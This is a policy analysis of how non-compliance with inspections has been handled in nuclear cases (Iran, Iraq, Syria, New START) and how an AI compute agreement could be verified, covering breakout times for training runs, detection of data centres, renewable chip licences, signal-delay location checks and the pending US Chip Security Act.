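Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The resolution needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for more time also failed a week later.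 The six earlier resolutions returned at midnight Greenwich time on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York).

Russia, China and Iran deny that the old sanctions returned. Iran's ambassador told the Council in December that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and no longer had any effect, according to UN News (2025). Britain replied in a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, that no alternative resolution had passed, so the process was complete. The resolution's text supports Britain on this point because it cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The expiry date therefore can't be used to show that they did not.

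China's objection that the Council never reached consensus on snapback is also weak, since the procedure was designed to work without consensus. A better objection is that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, 13 of the other 14 Council members disputed its right to do so, and the Council took no action. But the Europeans had never left the deal, and the resolution requires only that the notifying state believe there has been significant non-performance. The UN Secretariat accepted their notification and restored the sanctions list.

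Restoring the sanctions did not restore the means of monitoring them. The committee that oversees them needs its members' agreement to appoint a chair. In 2026, Western and Arab governments were still asking for a chair and a panel of experts, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) describes another attempt to reactivate the committee, made the day after the IAEA's referral. Russia and China had also blocked the Council's whole programme of work for March 2026 over the issue, according to a United Nations transcript.

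No member could veto a discussion of Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In June 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to hold a meeting on the sanctions committee. At the meeting, Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The designers of snapback had reversed the voting rule for the sanctions but left the committee and its panel under the ordinary rules.

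The threat of snapback may have helped with access. Iran signed the Cairo agreement during the 30-day snapback period and cited it as evidence of good faith. Inspectors kept visiting the undamaged sites that autumn, even after sanctions returned. But 14 months after the sanctions returned, Iran had still not opened any bombed facility to inspectors or reported where its enriched uranium was.

### Whether the cost changes the decision

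The best-known count of sanctions cases, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), judged about a third of some 200 episodes at least partly successful. The rate was about half when governments wanted only a modest change of policy. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the Hufbauer book and accepted only five, mainly because force had decided many of the others or the target had never really given in.

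Both counts leave out states that gave in before anyone imposed sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The states that go ahead tend to have little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions usually fall on the states least likely to give in. This would explain why sanctions look so ineffective against North Korea. It also means they are a poor tool for regaining inspectors' access to a country that has already chosen to endure them.

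How much a state loses by readmitting inspectors depends on what they would find. A state that has nothing to hide and does not fear an attack loses little, but one with a secret plant could lose the plant and face further penalties for having built it. Sanctions of the same severity are therefore more likely to restore access in the first state, which worries other governments less.

Iran between 2006 and 2015 is the strongest case for sanctions. American and European measures in 2012 cut its oil exports by more than half, and in November 2013, nearly seven years after the first UN sanctions, it accepted an interim deal that gave inspectors daily access to its main enrichment plants. By then Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000, and the United States had dropped its demand that enrichment stop completely. Sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but it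 accepted the inspectors in return for sanctions relief and permission to keep enriching.

The United States restored its sanctions in 2018 while Iran was still complying with the nuclear deal. Iran later ended the extra monitoring under a law that made sanctions relief the condition for keeping it. North Korea readmitted inspectors in 2007 after recovering about $25 million that had been frozen in a bank in Macau. The much heavier UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 did not bring inspectors back.

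The UN sanctions reimposed on Iran in September 2025 are a poor test of whether sanctions restore access. American sanctions had already cut off much of Iran's trade, so the UN measures probably added little, and Iran was soon at war again. In September 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. This suggests that Iran sees access mainly as something to exchange for sanctions relief and security. Sanctions give other governments something to offer in return, but only if they are willing to lift them.

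### Threatened force and force used

| Case | Threat or attack | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, February 1998 | American threat | Iraq opened the presidential palaces |
| Iraq, November 1998 | American and British threat | Inspectors returned within a week |
| Iraq, December 1998 | American and British attack | None for almost four years |
| Iraq, autumn 2002 | American threat | Inspectors returned with access to any site |
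| Syria, 2007 | Israeli attack | One visit to the bombed site in 2008, then refusal |
| Syria, 2013 | American threat | Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American attack | Undamaged sites only |
| Iran, February 2026 | Israeli and American attack | Bushehr only |

In these cases, access improved after each threat but after none of the attacks. The table makes threats look more effective than they are because it leaves out those that achieved nothing. The United States threatened North Korea in 2017 without getting an inspector into the country, and its threats against Iran in early 2026 did not open the bombed sites to inspectors. Judging the attacks by access alone is also misleading, since Israel bombed Syria's reactor to destroy it and had no interest in getting inspectors in.

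The threats that worked were backed by American forces in place or on their way, and the demand was specific enough for the other side to meet. The threatened government also had to believe that complying would prevent the attack. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with this assurance. Syria received it in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. The assurance to Iraq lost its value in 2003, when the United States invaded while inspectors were at work.

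The attacks on Iran have made such an assurance much harder to give. The attack of February 2026 came two days after a round of talks. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (Najafi, 2026), the ambassador told the Board that the United States had also violated the June memorandum within about three weeks. Iran now cites the threat of attack as its reason for keeping inspectors out, so another threat could strengthen its refusal.

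Force was more successful at damaging facilities. Reuters reported that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Grossi saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the bombed sites. Israel's 2007 attack stopped a reactor that inspections could not have stopped, because the IAEA did not know about it.

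Those gains came with a loss of knowledge about nuclear material. After June 2025 nobody could verify any of Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, warned the Security Council in July 2026 of a "lost continuity of knowledge" since the February attacks, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In Syria, 73 tonnes of uranium metal remained undeclared for almost 19 years after the bombing.

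An attack can also lead a state to pursue its nuclear programme in secret. Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Iraq to begin a larger, secret effort to build a bomb, which inspectors failed to find before the Gulf War. If Iran did the same, the attacks would have delayed its programme for an unknown time, and outside governments would have fewer ways of telling when the delay had ended.

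### New START and a party nobody could refer

Russia can veto any sanctions against itself, so referral was not an option when it stopped inspections under New START. This 2010 treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. In some inspections, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed covered to protect their design. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they agreed to pause them because of the pandemic.

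In August 2022 Russia refused to resume inspections under New START, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. The US State Department found Russia non-compliant in January 2023. The only forum for the dispute was a joint commission, which Russia had declined to attend. In February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

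The United States penalized Russia by withholding the same things in return. During 2023 it stopped giving Russia its regular data and most notifications about its forces, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It could do this quickly and without any other country's vote, but inspections did not resume. Russia had already decided that it could do without them, and it could learn much about American forces from public sources.

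Each government then relied on its own intelligence. Satellite images allow a fairly good count of silos, submarines and bombers, but they do not show how many warheads each missile carries. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. The department did not think Russia had gone far above the limit. That assessment was enough for American military planning but did not establish whether Russia was complying.

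Neither the United States nor Russia made a large, visible increase in its deployed forces while New START inspections were suspended. There was no enforcement to deter them, but each could add warheads to its existing missiles if the other did, and neither had much to gain by starting. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Its bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and hiding forces from them ended at the same time.

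## How fast a party leaving an AI agreement could act, and what others would see

Verification agreements for AI are still proposals. As of early December 2026, no treaty gave inspectors access to any country's AI chips or models, so no country has withdrawn from one. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for AI incidents, but the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention inspections. In November, their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Later that month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) were still exploring whether the two countries could cooperate on verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier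 AI*.

### What inspectors would check

Developers train an AI model through a long computation that sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three things governments might want to verify: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses.

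Several draft agreements limit the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in computing. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The institute's team acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

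*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set limits, which would ban runs at sizes ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Breaking the loosest limit would take a thousand times as much computation as breaking the strictest.

### The breakout calculation

The time a training run takes depends on its size and on how fast the chips work:

time = C ÷ (N × r)

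C is the size of the run in FLOP. N is the number of chips in H100-equivalents, which express a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. The last term, r, is the number of useful operations each one performs per second. An H100 can do about 10^15 a second in a number format common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. A realistic figure is 4 × 10^14, or about 40% utilisation. For 100,000 H100-equivalents:

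100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |

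Using ten times as many chips cuts the time to a tenth, and all the times would double if utilisation fell to 20%. The shortest times are unrealistic because it is hard to keep a million chips busy on one small run. By the same formula, the sixteen H100s in the 16-chip rule would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

A government that put its whole economy behind the effort could do far more computation. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a hypothetical American project with about 27 million H100-equivalents, which could do roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That assumes faster chips or better utilisation than the table does. At the table's rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the same run would take about 320 days.

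A party that exceeds the limit in seven hours does not necessarily gain anything dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A run of 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods would violate the strictest draft but probably produce a weaker model than R1. The formula covers only the final run, and a party that wanted a better model than anyone else's would also need data, experiments and failed attempts.

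*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country would need to catch up with an AI leader that has stopped work. A country six months behind would need 12 months if it kept working at full speed. But chips accumulate during a pause, and the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Two years into the pause, a country that secretly resumed work would catch up in 5.74 months. One that had as much computing power as the leader from the start would need only 4.4 months. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative, but whatever the exact figures, the time other parties have to respond shrinks each year if an agreement lets chip stocks grow.

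Better algorithms have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10^24, and 100,000 H100-equivalents could train it in 26 hours.

### Comparison with the nuclear cases

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days, close to the one month within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium. The run would take somewhat longer than the one to three weeks the agency allows for turning compounds of that uranium into bomb parts. North Korea said it needed about six months to reprocess its 8,000 fuel rods after the inspectors left.

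Governments would have to respond faster than they ever have in a nuclear case. The quickest referral described above, North Korea's in 1993, took 51 days. In that time, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

A bomb-maker also has to move material between plants, and each move gives others a chance to notice or intervene. An AI developer that already has a suitable data centre could switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run without moving any chips. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. A country that had to build a data centre first would therefore give much more warning than one that expelled inspectors from a working site.

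### What outsiders could still see

Large data centres are easier to watch than centrifuge halls because they use a great deal of electricity and release nearly all of it as heat, while centrifuge halls give off little. Without inspectors, though, outsiders would mostly learn that a site exists and how big it is.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling equipment | That a data centre exists, and roughly how many chips it could hold | Whether the chips are there, and what they compute |
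| Power supply | The most electricity the site can use | Whether it goes to training, inference or something else, such as cryptocurrency mining |
| Heat | That machines are running | Which model they are training or running, if any |
| Chip purchases | How many chips a country or company has obtained | Where they are now, and their use |
| Staff | That a project is hiring, or that known researchers have stopped publishing | What they are working on |
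| Network traffic | How much data a site exchanges with others | The content, if the operator encrypts it |
| Defectors | The purpose of the work, and which model it involves | Whether the account is true, and what happened after the person left |

Satellites work well only for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of some 2,000 square metres, but it needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. This equipment stands out, since only about 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all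 four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

These findings assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. Builders might disguise the cooling or put the data centre under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether underwater sites could be large enough to train frontier models.

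The treaty's limit determines how useful satellites are. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss, could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month but would need 79 years to break a limit of 10^27. Stricter limits give more protection against dangerous models but are much harder to verify from outside.

A party could also spread a training run over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about 5,000 chips might work together this way. This has been hard to do so far. The largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The sites would also have to exchange a lot of data, which an intelligence agency might notice.

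Outsiders would have the most trouble telling training from ordinary use. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Training on a single site needs little outside traffic, while a popular AI service constantly exchanges data with its users, so a busy site with little outside traffic might be training a model, but it might also be running scientific simulations. Scher and Thiergart think that measurements such as power use are probably not enough to classify the work if a government is trying to deceive the verifier. These measurements would be more useful if inspectors had first been able to look at the code, which is a reason to record them while inspectors still have access.

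Somebody who worked on a secret project could reveal it directly. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so a secret project would have to recruit from among them, and others might notice their absence. But Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Relying on one source that nobody can check is also risky, as it was with Curveball, the informant who invented Iraq's mobile biological plants.

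### How much computing power is already out of sight

Chip sales are a good starting point for outsiders trying to trace AI chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that many of the other 4.5 million are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

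Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. The researchers' catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. An earlier dataset of more than 500 systems, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10–20% of those in existence. Both relied on public sources, so governments probably know more.

China's stock of chips is especially uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's total. A single cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days. The estimate shows only that a large number of chips entered China without the usual sales records, not that anyone has assembled such a cluster.

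Analysts can also estimate computing power from its uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assigns a combined 45,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese government surveillance, military-related and industrial uses. Its author has the least confidence in this figure, because military AI leaves "essentially no public trace".

If an AI agreement began with a declaration, inspectors would subtract the number of declared chips from the number that factories had made and sold. Iraq's missing weapons show how the difference could mislead them. Some of the missing chips would have burned out or gone unrecorded by a reseller, and some might be in a secret data centre. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by visiting warehouses and checking serial numbers, but if the government withdrew early, they would have no way to explain the difference.

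### Why weights are different from uranium

Nuclear accounting works because removed material is missing from the stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same kind of accounting would not detect the theft, however many times it happened.

The copy is also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. By comparison, Iran's 60% enriched uranium would fill at least 16 cylinders.

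If inspectors returned to Iran and found all of its cylinders with the right contents, they would have largely accounted for the uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors who found a model's weights untouched would still not know how many copies existed elsewhere. If a government promised to delete a forbidden model, they could watch it delete one copy but could not verify that no others remained.

Inspectors might be able to prevent copying while they still had access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects an operator's data centre to the outside world. Each device would compute a short code from the data passing through, so an auditor could later demand the data and check that it matched. Once the operator removed the devices, somebody could copy everything in the building in an afternoon.

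A regime that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. Other governments could still respond, but they could no longer take the model away. Running a model takes chips, so they could try to limit how widely its owner used it.

A party leaving an AI agreement would also keep what its researchers had learned about algorithms under the agreement, just as North Korea's engineers still knew how to reprocess fuel after an eight-year freeze. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one algorithmic advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared.

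Chips are physical objects, so other governments have more influence over them, but that influence takes effect slowly. If exporters stopped deliveries on the day a party withdrew, the chips it already had would keep working unless they needed renewed permission to run. Past generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Over time, chips would fail, and the party would need replacement memory, power supplies and network equipment. An embargo would limit what the party could do in later years but would hardly affect a 29-day training run.

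### The dispute over chip stocks

Some supporters of a halt want to get rid of most AI chips, because any large stock lets its owner break out quickly. Scher and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their own draft. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Others would have plenty of time to notice and intervene.

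Their draft nevertheless lets the chips remain in monitored facilities, because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that strong verification and political will would stop a rogue state. This optimism is hard to reconcile with the case of Iran, where no government has managed to get inspectors back to the enriched uranium.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power. Large chip stocks are less of a problem under such a deal, as long as the threat is credible and the chips are within the other side's reach.

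Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger depends on a party's share of the world's chips or on the number it has. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be about half a percent of today's 20.2 million, so it would give its owner little advantage over rivals free to use the rest. If the world had scrapped nearly all its chips, the same cluster might be the most powerful anywhere. Reducing stocks would therefore make successful cheating more valuable. But if the main fear is that a model escapes human control, rivals' chips offer little protection. Scher and colleagues take this view and argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

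National intelligence may well be enough to detect the largest projects. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws around 100 megawatts, and setting one up means buying the chips, building a substation and hiring staff. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of national intelligence unclear, and outsiders missed the Yongbyon centrifuge hall until 2010.

Intelligence is also of limited help against a party that breaks out openly, because everyone would already know where the declared data centres were and that the inspectors had gone. The other governments would need time to respond, and limiting the party's stock of chips in advance is one way to get it. If the departing party had 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than nine months instead of 29 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would still take only three days, so even a tenfold cut would not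 give governments time to stop a violation of the strictest limit.

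## Chips that need renewed permission, and other measures installed in advance

A party that has enough chips when it withdraws can finish a forbidden training run before other governments agree on a response. Some researchers therefore want to install controls while the party still cooperates. In North Korea, the IAEA's seals and cameras stopped working once staff cut the seals and unplugged the cameras. A control built into a chip could keep working after the inspectors leave, because the chip would need renewed permission that only the other parties can give.

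### A licence that runs out

A chip with a renewable licence would work at full capacity only while it held a recent permission from a licensing body. James Petrie described a version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), under the name "offline licensing". The chip would need no internet connection, since staff could bring it the permission as a file. A typical design would work like this:

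1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, and a public key with which it can recognise the licensing body's signature.
2. The chip issues a request containing its identity, its counter reading and a random number.
3. The licensing body checks that the party is still meeting its obligations. If so, it signs a permission for that chip, covering a period or a fixed number of operations.
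4. The chip checks the signature and the random number, so nobody can reuse an old permission or one meant for another chip.
5. A counter inside the chip runs down as time passes or as the chip works.
6. If the counter reaches zero before a new permission arrives, the chip slows down, stops exchanging data with other chips, or shuts down.

After a withdrawal, the licensing body would only have to stop signing new licenses for the chips, which is much easier than winning nine votes and avoiding a veto in the Security Council.

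The chips need not stop completely. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might keep fast connections to one another but have only enough outside bandwidth for text. They could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, such a group would need about 62 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months for one of 10^24. This restriction therefore suits a high compute limit better than a low one.

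Renewable licences for AI chips were still a proposal in early December 2026. Petrie argued that updating the firmware, a chip's basic software, might add them to some existing models within a year. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, later planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported. Nvidia already sells software for sharing its processors that restricts performance if it can't obtain a licence from a server. That works for billing ordinary customers, but it wasn't designed to withstand a government trying to break it.

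### How much computation the licence leaves

The computation a party has left after withdrawing depends on its stock of chips and on the time remaining on their licences:

computation left = N × r × t

N and r have the same meaning as in the breakout calculation, and t is the time left on the licence in seconds. A party would probably withdraw just after a renewal, when t is longest. The licensing body can guard against this by spreading renewals evenly over the licence period, so that the average chip has half its licence left on any given day. The table is for 100,000 H100-equivalents.

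| Licence length | All chips just renewed | Renewals spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

With a 30-day licence and simultaneous renewals, the party would have just enough time to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. A weekly licence would give it about a quarter of the time it needed. To prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP, the licensing body would have to renew every chip's licence several times a day. These figures also assume that the party has done none of the run before withdrawing. If it had secretly completed half of the larger run by then, 15 days would be enough to finish it.

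A licence that permits a fixed number of operations does not need a reliable clock in every chip. An allowance of 10^21 operations per chip would give a stock of 100,000 chips 10^26 operations in total, however slowly the party used them. The total still grows with the number of chips, so if the stock doubled, the licensing body would have to halve the allowance or the licence period to keep the same margin.

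Short licences are risky for parties that comply. If the licence lasts six hours and the licensing body's computers fail for seven, every chip in every country loses capacity. A grace period would solve this, but a departing party would get it too. A weekly licence looks like a reasonable compromise for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but no licence length works well for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

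A licensing body also needs to know where the chips are, and the travel time of a signal can help. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

distance ≤ delay × signal speed ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives an answer 4 milliseconds after querying a chip that should be in Malaysia, the chip is at most 600 km away, even if the signal travelled at the vacuum speed, so it can't be in China. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

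A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive because busy networks and slow equipment also cause delay. An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, unless someone extracts its secret key. Another device near the server could then use the key to answer in the chip's place, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem.

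A missing response is harder to interpret, because the chip may be broken, in storage, disconnected or smuggled. If 1% of a million chips were out of service on an ordinary day, 10,000 silent chips would be normal, and that many could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP within days. If all of a country's chips went silent within an hour, other governments would know that it had cut the connection. They would still have only the chips' last known locations, and even a working location check does not show what a chip is computing. If the chips also needed a renewable licence to run, a chip that never reported would not get a renewal.

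Companies already use location tracking for chips. Google has similar tracking systems, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. Nvidia has built software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays, according to Szkutak's *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (2025). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds".

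### What Congress is preparing to require

The US Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to show that nobody has diverted them to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in late March 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. By July, it and two other chip bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

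The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

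On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval they needed to go into the final defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released that bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

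The details may still change. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered to the House bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be a signal-delay check, an on-site audit, or a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes, so it would not create a renewable licence.

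The bill has also become weaker in places. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original deadline was 180 days. The March version would have required companies to report when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June version made this reporting optional, although the government most needs to know about chips that don't respond to checks.

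Rehman, a blogger without legal training, wants the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill allows but doesn't require. Such records could later help verify a treaty, but they would cover few of the best chips in the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, and another bill would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months.

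### Keeping chips in another country

A party could also keep some of its chips abroad and use them over the internet. If it withdrew, the host could disconnect them or cut their power. A party with 90,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents abroad would be left with 10,000, and a training run using all its chips would take ten times as long.

Chinese companies already routinely use advanced chips remotely, in overseas data centres. Congress regards this as a loophole, and one of the pending bills, the AI Overwatch Act, targets it. That makes sense for export control, since the companies get computing power the United States wants to deny them. But under an agreement that permitted some Chinese AI development, remote use would be an advantage, because the chips would be out of Beijing's physical control.

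The host could seize its guest's chips for its own use or try to copy the models on them. Two rivals that hosted each other's chips would each hold something valuable, but the first to withdraw might gain more computing power than it lost. A neutral host would reduce this danger. Governments would probably still keep their military models at home, so the chips that stayed there would need other controls.

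Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a smaller shared data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. It would run checks on confidential data without revealing the data to either government. They judged in 2025 that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their plan also requires special verification hardware in the data centres it covers.

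### Records and sensors beyond the host's control

Iran could withhold the IAEA's camera recordings because they were stored in Iran. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring monitoring devices to send data abroad as soon as they record it. Power readings are small enough for this, since one four-byte reading per second from each of 100,000 chips comes to about 35 gigabytes a day. The traffic between chips is far larger and more sensitive, so the devices might send only short codes for checking the full records later, like those proposed for a data centre's outside cables. The codes could not replace records that the inspected party had destroyed.

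A party worried about espionage could encrypt the data and split the key among several governments, so that no government could read the data alone. The stored data would cover only the period up to the day of withdrawal, but would include a baseline for inspectors who might return years later.

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of sealed sensors that report continuously: devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and meters that measure quantities such as power use. A verifier could use the meters to estimate how much computing a site had done and compare it with the declared work. If the party cut the connection, the record would end and the other governments would know within minutes, which matters if they have only weeks to act.

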